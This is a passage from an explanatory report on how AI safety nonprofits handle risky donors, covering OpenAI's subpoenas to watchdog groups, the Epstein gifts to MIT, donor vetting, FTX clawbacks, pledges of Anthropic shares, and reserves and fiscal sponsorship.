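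Encode had a weak link to Musk. It had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments and had received money from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity that Musk advises, according to a news story reposted by MEXC. Encode told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. By October it had heard nothing more.

Being open about its donors might have spared Encode some suspicion, but probably not the subpoena. Tyler Johnston also received one. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes him as the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

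OpenAI gained little publicly from the subpoenas. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. When Calvin described the subpoena in October, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoenas still harmed the groups. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life, and in 2026 the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed the subpoenas among the things that had unsettled non-profit leaders about OpenAI.

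Musk is a controversial donor rather than a tainted one, because the complaint about him was that he had an interest in the outcome, not that his money belonged to someone else. A group can answer that complaint by disclosing the gift and showing that the donor has no say in its work. If the money came from fraud, disclosing the gift would not repay the victims.

The public treats the two kinds of donor differently as well. In *When tainted money should fund public goods* (2023), Rahwan and Leuker gave each participant a short description of a donor and asked whether an institution should accept the gift. They put the question to two large samples of Americans, of 2,019 and 2,566 people, and to 694 professional fundraisers:

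| Donor | Public: would accept | Fundraisers: would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a company that some people think harmful, no conviction | 84% | 80% |
| Convicted of investment fraud, source of the gift unclear | 52% | 37% |
| Convicted of investment fraud, gift came from the fraud | 18% | Not asked |

An FTX grant belongs in the last row, but the participants knew about the conviction before they decided, while AI safety groups accepted FTX's money before anyone had accused Bankman-Fried of a crime. The 18 percent is therefore a better guide to how people would judge a group that kept unspent money after the verdict than one that took it innocently.

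Fundraisers were also warier of large gifts than small ones. Only a quarter of them would have accepted $100,000 from a convicted fraudster. Hiding the donor's name made gifts only slightly more acceptable to either group, so an institution gains little by keeping a tainted donor secret, even while the secret holds.

### Epstein and the MIT Media Lab

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to keep quiet about gifts from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a child for prostitution. He gave MIT $850,000 between 2002 and 2017, some of it after his plea, according to The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026). Much of the later money went to the Media Lab, a research centre for technology and design, which recorded his gifts as anonymous. A fact-finding report that MIT commissioned and published in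 January 2020 found that senior administrators knew about the conviction and allowed the gifts on the understanding that they would be small and unpublicised.

Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, resigned in September 2019, within a day of a magazine article about the lab's concealment of Jeffrey Epstein's gifts. In all, the gifts led two scientists to resign and MIT to suspend a third, according to *Epstein files reveal deeper ties to scientists than previously known*. They averaged less than $60,000 a year, a tiny sum for a university as rich as MIT.

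Epstein's crimes were grave enough that gifts accepted openly after 2008 would also have caused outrage. In Rahwan and Leuker's experiment, only 36 percent of the public would have taken money from a man convicted of sexual assault, even if he had earned it honestly. But secrecy made things worse, because it showed that the recipients knew how others would see the gifts. Rahwan and Leuker cite MIT as a case where an institution's insistence on anonymity itself angered people. Secrecy also kept staff and students from objecting while the university could still have refused the money.

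AI safety groups that took FTX's money were in a better position because they did not know of any crime and most, like ARC, had no reason to hide the grant.

Epstein's gifts came back into the news on 30 January 2026, when the US Department of Justice released about three million pages from its files. The main new information about MIT is that Epstein's 2014 trust named the university as a contingent beneficiary, third in line. This shows his intention but doesn't show that MIT received anything. The Tech also confirmed that the people named in the 2020 report, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, appear in the files, though a mention there is not evidence of wrongdoing.

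The files' link to the AI safety field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In October 2016, eight years after Epstein's guilty plea, Yudkowsky sent him a description of MIRI's work and finances, *What MIRI does, and why* (Yudkowsky, 2016). Epstein (2016) replied by asking when MIRI's fundraiser had begun and whether it was really 66 percent unfunded with 12 days left. Yudkowsky (2016) gave the dates and worried that some donors might have held back because they had heard of a $500,000 grant to MIRI. The exchange shows that Epstein was interested, but not that he gave anything.

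According to an informal comment by someone at MIRI, who warned that the institute had neither approved nor carefully checked it, Epstein gave $50,000 to an open-source software project in 2009. MIRI was the project's fiscal sponsor, and nobody there noticed the name. Ben Goertzel, an artificial general intelligence researcher, acknowledges in *Goertzel vs Epstein* that Epstein's foundations gave modest sums to organisations that helped with his research, but says he did not know about Epstein's crimes.

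People who turned down Jeffrey Epstein's money can still be named in the Epstein files. In 2010 an intermediary for Epstein approached the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about funding a research project. He had not heard of Epstein and asked his mother, who warned him about "getting sucked into this slime machine", according to Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026). Aaronson never met Epstein and had forgotten about the approach until this year, when he learned that his name appears in the files 26 times.

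## How can a group vet a donor, and would vetting have caught FTX?

Aaronson avoided Epstein by asking his mother, and anyone who searched for Epstein's name in 2010 could have found the guilty plea. Bankman-Fried had no criminal record in mid-2022, and much of his press coverage was admiring, so a standard background check would probably have cleared him. Calls to a few people who had worked for him would have turned up serious complaints about how he handled money, but no evidence that he was stealing it.

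### What the law requires

*Donation Fraud* (2018), a helpsheet for British charities, describes due diligence on a donor as practical checks on the giver's identity, credentials and good standing. American law requires little of this. Sanctions rules bar a group from taking money from anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, and a group can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know the donor was listed. The rules don't prescribe a check, but the list is free to search. A charity must also name its large donors to the IRS each year, usually those who gave at least $5,000. For many publicly supported charities, the threshold is instead more than 2 percent of all contributions, if that is higher. If a donor claims a deduction of more than $5,000 for donated cryptocurrency, the charity has to sign the donor's tax form, and it must tell the IRS if it sells the coins within three years.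 None of these rules requires the charity to ask how the donor made their money.

Trustees in England and Wales have a wider duty. Their regulator, the Charity Commission, states in *Charities* (2011) that they must check donors. Its toolkit says they should take reasonable steps to identify a donor, verify the identity where the risk is high, know the donor's business, know what the donor wants from the charity, and watch for anything odd. They needn't question every gift or identify people who drop coins in a tin, but they should look harder at the money's origin if the public has raised concerns about a donor's business or country. As a guide, they should report unverified or suspicious donations of £25,000 or more. If they suspect that a gift came from crime, they should set it apart and tell the police, without contacting the donor or returning the money.

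The Commission criticised the trustees of an appeal for medical aid to Iraq for making too few enquiries about large donations, which were connected with improper deals under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme. The trustees knew about the sanctions on Iraq, and the Commission found that they should have been extremely vigilant.

British trustees can't refuse a gift just because they distrust the donor, since there is a presumption in favour of accepting gifts. They must always refuse money from crime, according to the Charity Commission's *The UK's charitable spirit must be nurtured* (2024). In less clear cases, they should weigh the work they could not afford without the gift against the reasons to refuse it. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises universities to work out how a donor's bad reputation would damage their charitable purposes, and how likely that is, before relying on moral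 objections.

The Fundraising Regulator's code requires checks in proportion to the size and nature of a gift, but it is a professional standard, not a statute. Using commercial databases, a written gift acceptance policy, audited accounts and blockchain tracing is good practice, but no general rule in either country compels a charity to do so.

### A tiered check

Effective Ventures now checks the background of everyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000, according to Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Zach Robinson became chief executive of its American charity after FTX collapsed. He warns others against copying the threshold without thought, since $50,000 was less than 0.1 percent of what the two charities received in 2023. For a group that spends $2 million a year it would be 2.5 percent. Such a group might use these tiers:

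| Gift | Checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | Sanctions list if the donor is unfamiliar | Staff |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | Identity, sanctions list, name of the payer, news and court search | Director |
| $50,000 to $200,000 | Also source of wealth, source of the gift, ownership of the paying company | Director and a board member |
| Over $200,000, or any gift with a warning sign | Also audited accounts, related-party dealings, crypto tracing, calls to former colleagues | Full board |

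A group should first establish who the donor is, because the other searches depend on it. It needs the donor's full legal name and country, or a company's registration number, and should confirm these in a public register. A donor can stay anonymous to the public as long as someone responsible at the group knows who they are.

The source of a donor's wealth and the source of a particular gift can differ. A founder may have made her fortune honestly by selling her first company, then pay a grant from the account of her second, which is failing. The group should ask how she became rich and which account the grant will come from, and request evidence for each answer, such as a public record of the sale or a letter from her bank. Donors are less likely to take offence if all donors above the threshold get the same questions.

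When the money arrives, the group should compare the payer's name with the grant agreement. The Charity Commission says trustees should question a payment from a known donor through an unknown party. For an American group, the payer's identity also affects whether the charitable safe harbor can apply. If a company is paying, the group should find out who owns it, whether its board approved the gift and whether it can pay its debts.

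A search for litigation should cover court dockets, regulators' enforcement notices and newspapers where the donor does business. For each allegation, the group should check whether it was proved, how old it is, and whether the articles reporting it all repeat one source.

The first thing to check in a donor's audited accounts is which companies the auditor examined. An audit of an exchange is not reliable evidence about a separate trading firm with the same owner. The notes on related-party dealings describe loans and sales between companies under common control, and a large loan from an exchange to its owner's other business is a reason not to go ahead with the donation. A board member who can read a balance sheet can make these checks in an evening, but detecting false accounts requires forensic accountants.

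If the gift is in cryptocurrency, the group can ask for the sending address and have a blockchain analysis firm trace the coins back through the public ledger. The trace may lead to a hacked wallet, a sanctioned address or a mixing service, which pools coins to hide where they came from. It usually stops at an exchange, because exchanges pool customers' coins and keep private records of who owns what.

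For the largest gifts, the board should talk to people who used to work with the donor, including some whom the donor did not suggest. These calls take little effort and can reveal things that have never appeared in court records or the news.

### Who decides, and what goes in the file

A written policy lets a group establish who can refuse a gift before a large offer makes refusing awkward. The person who courted the donor should not approve the gift, and anyone with ties to the donor should stay out of the decision. MIT's administrators knew about Epstein's conviction, so a better background search would not have helped them, but a rule requiring people outside the fundraising chain to review such gifts might have.

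The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Creating a Donations Acceptance and Refusal Policy* points out that a charity's governing document may contain a power to refuse gifts or a ban on returning them, so the charity should read it before drafting a policy. The policy should then list the gifts the charity will never take. These include gifts with illegal conditions and gifts from people who lacked the mental capacity to decide, according to Furness's *New guidance on when trustees should accept, refuse, or return*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's 2024 guidance.

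For each large gift, the group should keep a record of the searches it ran and their dates, the donor's answers, who made the decision, and why. The Charity Commission wants trustees to record refusals and decisions to accept high-risk gifts. It seldom intervenes in these decisions, but it may if trustees cannot show that they followed a considered process.

A donor who passes vetting once may not pass later, so a group should repeat the check yearly during a long grant and whenever a gift moves the donor into a higher tier. It should also repeat the check if the donor starts paying from a different company, a regulator or former employee makes an accusation, the donor's auditor or finance chief leaves suddenly, or the donor asks for some of the money back.

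### What a check on FTX would have found

Suppose the FTX Foundation had offered an AI safety group $400,000 in June 2022. The group could easily have learned that Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda. The owner of an exchange who also trades on it has an obvious opportunity to favour his own firm or lend it customers' money. The group would also have seen that FTX operated from the Bahamas through many affiliated companies, and that Bankman-Fried's fortune came from crypto and was only a few years old.

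A group would have needed to ask around to learn about the 2018 departures from Alameda. Much of what is public about them comes from comments under the Future Fund team's resignation statement (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Former employees and others began posting these comments as FTX collapsed. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Alameda, wrote that many of its staff left at once after about six months. He said they complained of extreme risks, large losses, poor safeguards on moving money and no clear separation between investors' money and Alameda's own. He also said that Bankman-Fried had registered the firm in his name alone after agreeing to share ownership with his co-founders.

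Another former employee disputed parts of Vaughan's account but thought the complaint about risk was the most accurate. A third recalled that Alameda made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from price differences in Japan, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement. In hindsight, the complaint about mixed money is the most striking, because mixing customers' money with Alameda's was later central to the fraud.

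Some of this information reached people who might have acted on it. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reported, from interviews and documents, that effective altruism leaders had heard from 2018 on that he was unethical, duplicitous and negligent. A former Alameda employee responded in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper relationship with Alameda. That is true of the theft, but a board doesn't need proof of theft to decide against relying on a donor for half its budget.

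A reference call might still have failed. One commenter under the Beckstead statement had asked around in 2021 to find out whether Bankman-Fried broke agreements. He heard only that the break-up had been hard and that those who left felt cheated, and he tentatively concluded that Bankman-Fried kept his word. The former employee who described the Japanese trades had told several people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but suspected they took it as hyperbole. He himself had liked Bankman-Fried at first and noticed no warning signs when they met.

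Habryka got much clearer warnings. He wrote in the same discussion that almost everyone he asked told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone took the money anyway. Habryka reasoned that accepting money from someone with bad values left better funders with more to spend elsewhere, and he expected FTX's grants to come with more freedom. He was warier of a long-term tie and encouraged Lightcone to borrow from a different funder to buy its property.

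The group in the example could not have discovered Alameda's $65 billion credit line or the customer deposits in its bank accounts. Audited accounts would have falsely reassured the group, because the main exchange had them, and Ray later told the court that he did not trust them. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* also quotes him as saying he had never "seen such a complete failure of corporate controls". Blockchain tracing would not have helped with grants paid in dollars.

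Some grantees' own bank records did show one odd detail. The video makers' $400,000 came from North Dimension, a name with no obvious link to a charitable foundation. If they had asked, FTX could have truthfully replied that North Dimension was an affiliate. They would at least have learned that a company was paying, and that its creditors might therefore have a claim to the grant.

Professional investors lost more than $1.7 billion in FTX, although they had more at stake than any grantee and more power to demand documents, so it is unreasonable to blame a five-person research group for missing the fraud. A group could still be blamed for ignoring visible risks. FTX's offer would have gone to the full board under the tiered check, for several reasons, before anyone suspected a crime.

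### What Effective Ventures changed

Effective Ventures had a due diligence policy before November 2022, but Robinson could not tell how much effort anyone had put into investigating donors. After FTX collapsed, the organization's leaders hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. They wanted to prepare for a possible lawsuit, show the Charity Commission that they were acting, and learn whether anyone should lose a position of influence. The investigation ended in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the crimes. Legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000, not counting staff time.

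Robinson declined to publish more because the details could expose confidences and waive legal privilege. Outsiders therefore have no account from Mintz of how people interpreted the earlier warnings. Robinson also opposed a further public investigation because he thought people with useful information would insist on anonymity, so the result would not persuade sceptics.

The new process relies partly on World-Check One, a commercial database of legal cases and reported misconduct. Effective Ventures also keeps a list of people whose money it will not take and gives more weight to judgements of character, even without evidence of a crime. By the time Robinson wrote, Effective Ventures had not returned any gifts over such concerns, but one of its projects had decided not to approach a donor. He still thought the process would probably miss another FTX, because databases list people who have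 already been caught. He believed that exposing FTX would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

The governance changes may matter more than the database. Both boards have entirely new members, and the charities hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. Board members and chief executives now have a formal process for declaring conflicts of interest. The Charity Commission had found that trustees and staff received no formal training on how to recognize or raise one.

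### How often large donors turn out to be frauds

Nobody has measured this directly. The closest study, *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories*, looked at billionaires and other very rich people who have promised to give away most of their wealth. The researchers searched the web and Wikipedia for lawsuits and crimes involving 115 of the 232 signatories, then stopped because the work took too long. Of those 115, 25 percent had been accused of financial misconduct, 10 percent had been convicted of a crime, and 4 percent had spent at least a day in jail.

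The 10 percent figure counts civil judgments as convictions, such as a court's finding against someone in a regulator's lawsuit, and one commenter called it blatantly false for that reason. It also counts offences with no bearing on a gift, such as the illegal yacht licence that led to one of the longest prison sentences in the data, given to a Norwegian businessman. On the other hand, rich defendants often settle without admitting anything, and some frauds never come to light.

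*YCombinator fraud rates* gives a lower estimate, finding that about 1 to 2 percent of companies worth over $100 million and backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, had faced serious allegations of fraud. Most of these companies are young, so some frauds may not have surfaced yet, and an allegation against a company may not involve the founder who donates.

A commenter on the Giving Pledge study suggested estimating the risk per year instead. If 10 percent of donors have a serious scandal of any kind after becoming rich, and they have been rich for 20 years on average, the risk is 0.5 percent per donor per year. That is 2 percent over four years, the usual state lookback period, though the inputs are invented. The commenter suspected that the largest donors to effective altruism were perhaps ten times riskier, because Bankman-Fried and another crypto entrepreneur had been convicted within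 a few years of becoming rich, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny.

Two percent is therefore a rough working guess for an established donor, and a young crypto fortune deserves a higher one. Imagine a check that catches half of all frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest donors. Applied to 1,000 donors, it gives these results:

| Share who are frauds | Frauds caught | Honest donors flagged | Chance a flagged donor is a fraud | Chance a cleared donor is a fraud |
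|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 or 3 | 50 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 53% | 5.5% |

At 2 percent, a group that refused every flagged donor would turn away almost five honest donors for each fraud it avoided. That is worth doing only if a fraudulent gift does at least about five times as much harm as an honest one does good. Otherwise, a flag should lead to a closer look. If a second, independent check caught 80 percent of the flagged frauds and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the flagged honest donors, the donors who failed both checks would include about eight frauds for every five honest people. Refusing those donors would make much more sense.

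A clean vetting result lowers the risk that a donor will fail from the same 2 percent to only about 1 percent, so the group still has to plan for a possible failure.

### Who should do the checking?

A project with a $50,000 grant cannot afford forensic accountants. If each of FTX's roughly 1,200 donations had prompted $5,000 of checks, the recipients would have spent about $6 million, mostly on repeating one another's searches. A large funder or a shared service could investigate each new donor once and give small groups the result, and it would have enough influence to demand the donor's financial accounts.

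Pooling also helps with information that people won't publish. Several commenters under the Beckstead statement had kept quiet about Bankman-Fried because they feared retaliation, had promised confidentiality or worried about slander. A vetting office could take such reports in confidence and compare them. Commenters also proposed an investigative newspaper for the movement and a prediction market on rumours, though one thought Bankman-Fried could have spent enough to move the market's price.

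If groups share one vetter, its mistakes would affect all of them. The most likely candidates for the role are also the field's main funders, who know the donors socially and may be co-funding projects with them. In 2022 many small groups were probably reassured when respected organisations accepted FTX's money, and this informal kind of pooled vetting failed. Small groups should still do simple checks themselves, ask what the shared investigation covered, and keep the right to refuse a donor who passes it.

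Vetting also leaves a record that other people may later read. A file showing that the group asked about a warning and got a documented answer supports a good-faith defence. If the file contains a warning that nobody followed up, a bankruptcy estate's lawyers can use it to argue that the group should have known. If a lawyer runs the sensitive enquiries, some of the advice may stay private, but a group that cites its checks to prove good faith may have to disclose them.

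Avoiding questions is no safer, because even the lenient test of good faith excludes people who deliberately avoided finding out. Habryka publicly described his doubts about Bankman-Fried within weeks of the bankruptcy, about 18 months before the estate sued. Those comments could have hurt Lightcone if the case had depended on good faith. A group with similar doubts should write down what it heard and from whom, ask the donor about it, and record the answer before accepting the money.

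## How should risky gifts be structured, and how much should be held in reserve?

A donor who passes every check may still lose the fortune behind a pledge, or turn out to have given away other people's money, which the organization may then have to return. Taking all the cash at once avoids the risk of an unpaid pledge, while taking small instalments and keeping plenty unspent limits the damage from a clawback. Before negotiating, the organization needs to decide which problem a particular donor is more likely to cause. For most donors it is an unpaid pledge, because honest fortunes shrink far more often than frauds are discovered.

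### Pledges that may shrink or never arrive

When the Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, Beckstead and colleagues warned that the fund probably could not honour "many committed grants". Reuters found some recipients without promised money and others trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Protos reported that FTX had approved another $1.5 million for Lightcone as late as October. Effective Ventures had been counting on millions more from FTX over the following years. One reader of Robinson's reflections called it a serious misjudgement to depend so heavily on that money that losing it caused a crisis. FTX's giving could have stopped even without fraud, because crypto prices were falling.

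Shares in AI companies now raise the same problem. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, sold its shares at $83 each when it went public in November. The stock opened at $111.50 on the 19th and closed at $87.64 four days later. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) recalculates an estimate of the value of the shares that the company and its staff had set aside for charity, which fell from $156 billion to $144 billion over the same four days. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

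Recipients will also have to wait for the money. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, and that many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring. Some of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. These funds have no annual payout requirement.

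Suppose an employee promises an AI safety group 10,000 Anthropic shares on the first day of trading. The shares are worth $1,115,000 at the opening price and $876,400 four days later. If the group hired based on the first figure, it would be almost $240,000 short before it could sell any shares. The group should ask for a pledge in dollars, with the number of shares adjusting to the price, so that the donor bears the price risk.

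Once shares or coins arrive, the group should sell them as soon as it is allowed to. Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, lost about three-fifths of its market value between November 2021 and November 2022, so a $1 million gift kept for that year would have shrunk to about $400,000. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) shows that its American charity had an unrealised investment gain of £3.7 million in the year to June 2021 and a loss of £2.2 million the year after. An American public charity normally pays no tax on the gain when it sells donated shares, so it has little reason to hold them. Keeping $1 million of donated ether amounts to buying it with cash, which few boards would vote to do. Selling still carries a risk, because if the donor later goes bankrupt and the coins have risen, the estate may ask for their later value, and courts have not settled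 which date counts.

A pledge should be in writing, with amounts, dates and a sentence committing the donor's heirs and estate. Some American states enforce a signed charitable pledge on its own, while others require proof that the charity gave something in return or spent money in reliance on it. The agreement should therefore state what the group will do because of the pledge, such as hire two people by June. Many sponsors of donor-advised funds will not let a donor use the account to pay a binding personal pledge, so donors who plan to give that way may refuse to sign one. An enforceable pledge helps most when a solvent donor has lost interest, though the group may not want other donors to see it sue. If the donor is bankrupt, the pledge only gives the group a claim alongside other creditors.

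Because of this, a group should hire only against cash in hand. A group with $600,000 in the bank and a $900,000 pledge could pay five researchers $150,000 a year each for two years if the whole pledge arrived. It should hire two, and offer the other three jobs when the money comes. The anti-poverty charity GiveDirectly is preparing for a surge in AI donations in a similar spirit. This year it raised money specifically to build up its supply of the mobile phones recipients need for its transfers, and its chief executive told Pollard that he didn't know exactly what would happen.

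Limits on one donor's share are harder to keep. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But an AI safety group can hardly refuse half its income when a single funder supplies about half the field's money. It can instead limit the share of its fixed costs, such as permanent salaries and rent, that one donor covers. If the limit were one third, any further money from that donor would pay for work the group could stop at short notice, such as fellowships or computing time. Even a group with three funders is at risk if all of them can leave. By its own very rough estimate in 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure had lost two-thirds of its funding sources since 2022 and owed another sixth to the FTX settlement.

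### Terms that limit a clawback

If the concern is fraud, the group should first ask who is paying. Only a personal gift can qualify for the charitable safe harbor, and it helps only if the money was really the donor's own. A founder who draws $1 million from a failing company and donates it the next day is in effect giving away the company's money. The safest source is a foundation that the donor endowed long ago. If a company put $50 million into a foundation six years before going bankrupt, the usual lookback period for that transfer has expired, and the foundation's grants are probably safe too. The Future Fund had no such endowment and paid its grants out of company accounts.

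In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. He is mostly right, because the risk of clawback depends on the donor's finances on the day of the gift, not on a later crash. The exception is a gift from a donor who had borrowed heavily against the shares and was already insolvent when giving them away.

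Instalments limit the damage because some of the money may still be unpaid if the donor fails. When FTX collapsed, ProPublica had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation (ProPublica, 2022). It ended the arrangement and agreed in November 2023 to return the $1.6 million. If the whole $5 million had arrived on the first day, the demand could have been about three times as large. But instalments don't protect money already received. FTX paid CFAR in 15 transfers over seven months, and the estate sued over all of them.

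Instalments leave the group at risk if the donor stops paying, so the payment schedule should depend on the donor. If the donor is an established investor whose shares swing in price, the group should ask for the full gift up front. If the donor owns a three-year-old crypto exchange, quarterly payments are better, provided that the group never commits to spend more than it has received and repeats its checks on the donor before each payment.

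A group can keep a doubtful gift in a separate bank account. This records how much was left when the news broke, which made repayment simpler for ARC and helped Effective Ventures with its regulator. A separate account does not cap what the group owes, because a court's judgment is against the whole organisation, and it makes the money easier for prosecutors or victims to trace. Good records of other donors' gifts may matter more. A commenter on Robinson's post noted that in some jurisdictions a donor's restrictions also bind the charity's creditors, if the charity manages its finances correctly. A properly documented $500,000 grant for interpretability research might then be protected from a claim over another donor's money.

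Donor warranties are written promises in the grant agreement, such as that the money is lawfully the donor's, that he is solvent and will remain so after the gift, and that no customer or lender has a claim on the money. If a warranty proves false, the group can sue for breach, but by then the donor is usually bankrupt or in prison. A thief will sign a false warranty, but an honest finance director may refuse to, and having one can show that the group asked the right questions. A promise from a separate, solvent party to cover any clawback protects the group much better, though few donors will provide one. A clause saying that the grant is non-refundable does not prevent clawback, because the donor cannot sign away his creditors' rights.

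Insurance may not cover the return of a tainted gift. Directors' and officers' policies pay when someone sues board members over their decisions, and those sold to non-profits usually cover the organisation as well. But insurers generally refuse to reimburse money the insured had no right to keep, and American courts have often agreed that returning it is not a loss. Policies may also exclude claims arising from facts the group already knew when it bought cover. The insurer may still pay for lawyers, which would have saved Lightcone about $600,000.

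Most of these policies cover only claims that the group receives and reports while the policy is in force. When a donor collapses, the group should notify its insurer of a possible claim immediately, because the insurer may exclude that donor by name at the next renewal.

### Sponsors and shared charities

Under the most common form of fiscal sponsorship, a project is part of the sponsor, which employs its staff, signs its contracts and owns its money. In another form, the project is a separate organisation and the sponsor passes gifts on to it as grants. In the first form, a demand to repay the project's gifts falls on the sponsor, which has to meet it from whatever unrestricted money it has.

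The FTX estate sued CFAR over money meant mostly for Lightcone. CFAR's reasoning workshops had little to do with Lightcone's work on LessWrong and a Berkeley hotel, but a $4.9 million judgment would have been against CFAR and would have put any unrelated project within CFAR at risk too.

Effective Ventures was a much larger example. In the year to June 2022, its two charities housed 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the donor adviser Longview, a magazine and a manor house used for conferences, among other projects. The charities' combined income from grants and donations rose from £39.7 million to £140.1 million in a year. They ended the year with £87.6 million, of which £41.8 million was restricted to particular purposes and £25.9 million counted as free reserves. The FTX settlement would have taken about 85 percent of those free reserves at the exchange rate of the time.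 Projects that had never applied to FTX could have lost their reserves because other projects had applied.

That did not happen, because unspent FTX grants and a willing donor covered the bill. Effective Ventures told readers of *Habryka's quick takes* that none of its projects would have to find additional money. Having two charities also helped a little, since each settled only for what it had received. But they were not fully independent. According to Effective Ventures (2023), the British charity was the sole member of the American one until December 2022, which gave it much the same control as a parent company.

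When a project leaves a charity, the liability also stays with the charity that took the money. The Atlas Fellowship became independent sometime in the year to June 2023, but the American charity's settlement later in 2023 still included the $2.5 million that FTX had given for it.

Sponsors earn little for taking on this risk. Lightcone Infrastructure says they usually charge between 6 and 12 percent of a project's income. A sponsor that charges 10 percent on a $400,000 grant earns $40,000 and may later face a demand for the full $400,000. Lightcone is now a sponsor itself. It received about $1 million for other projects in 2025 and charged most of them nothing. Hosts also bear other legal risks. When the managers of the Long Term Future Fund closed it, one explained that the unusual grants he was keenest on had often created the most legal risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective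 Altruism, and that he had begun to choose grants with that risk in mind.

A sponsor can protect its other projects through the sponsorship agreement. The agreement can let the sponsor refuse any gift and hold back part of a doubtful one until the lookback period ends, and it can specify whose money the sponsor will use first if someone demands repayment. A project choosing a sponsor should ask which donors fund the sponsor's other projects.

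Separate legal entities give better protection than a shared one if each receives and spends its own money. If a group keeps its conference centre in one company and its research in another, a claim over a research grant should not normally reach the building. The estate still sued Lightcone Rose Garden LLC despite this separation. Every entity also needs its own accounts, tax filings and board meetings. Robinson still thinks fiscal sponsorship can be good if it is done correctly, and for a three-person project the burden of running its own entity may well outweigh the risk of sharing one.

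### Moving assets after the donor fails

These arrangements work only if the group makes them early. Once a donor has collapsed, the estate may already count as a creditor of the charity, even if it has not sued and the charity disputes the debt. If the charity then gives its website and bank balance to a new organisation, the estate can challenge that transfer under the same fraudulent-transfer laws it uses against the original gift. The badges of fraud in the model state act include a pending or threatened lawsuit, a transfer to insiders and a transfer of nearly everything the debtor owns. The new organisation would be unlikely to qualify for the good-faith defence if the same people ran it.

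Ordinary spending, such as salaries and rent, is usually safe because staff and landlords give value in return. Selling an asset at a fair price is usually safe too. Paying out next year's regrants early is not, because regrants are gifts and the group would be drawing its own grantees into the dispute.

Habryka put off his plans for Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. because of FTX. The company therefore held almost nothing when the estate sued it, so nobody could accuse it of sheltering assets. Effective Ventures waited as well, and said that its projects would become independent organisations only when it announced its two settlements. It expected the process to take one to two years.

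### A reserve for a $2 million gift

Suppose a donor gives a group $2 million at once, and the group plans to spend it evenly over 24 months, or about $83,000 a month. If the donor then goes bankrupt, the group stops spending the gift immediately. Its shortfall is the amount it has to repay minus what is left of the gift.

In the worse of two outcomes, an organization that received a $2 million gift repays all of it. In the other, it settles for half and spends another 15 percent of the gift on lawyers, for a total of $1.3 million. The settlement and legal proportions follow Lightcone's rounded description of its own case.

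| Months after the gift | Unspent | Gap if it repays everything | Gap if it pays half plus legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0M | None | None |
| 6 | $1.5M | $0.5M | None |
| 12 | $1.0M | $1.0M | $0.3M |
| 18 | $0.5M | $1.5M | $0.8M |
| 24 | $0 | $2.0M | $1.3M |

At month 12, the group needs $1 million or $300,000 from elsewhere. The $300,000 figure is probably optimistic, because legal costs do not shrink in proportion to the gift. If the lawyers cost $600,000, as Lightcone's did, the total would be $1.6 million and the gap would double to $600,000. The group would also lose the second year of the project and might want to give its staff three months' notice, which would cost $250,000.

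If the group has a 2 percent chance of paying the $1.3 million, its expected cost is $26,000, about two months of one researcher's salary. Although this average favors taking the gift, the full payment could force the group to close and end work that other donors had funded. The reserve is there to prevent insolvency, and a large charity that could absorb the $1.3 million would not need one.

The cheapest way to build a reserve is to spend the gift more slowly. If the group spread the $2 million over 36 months instead of 24, it would have $1.33 million at month 12, enough for the settlement and fees. At month 24 its gap would be about $630,000, roughly half the figure in the table.

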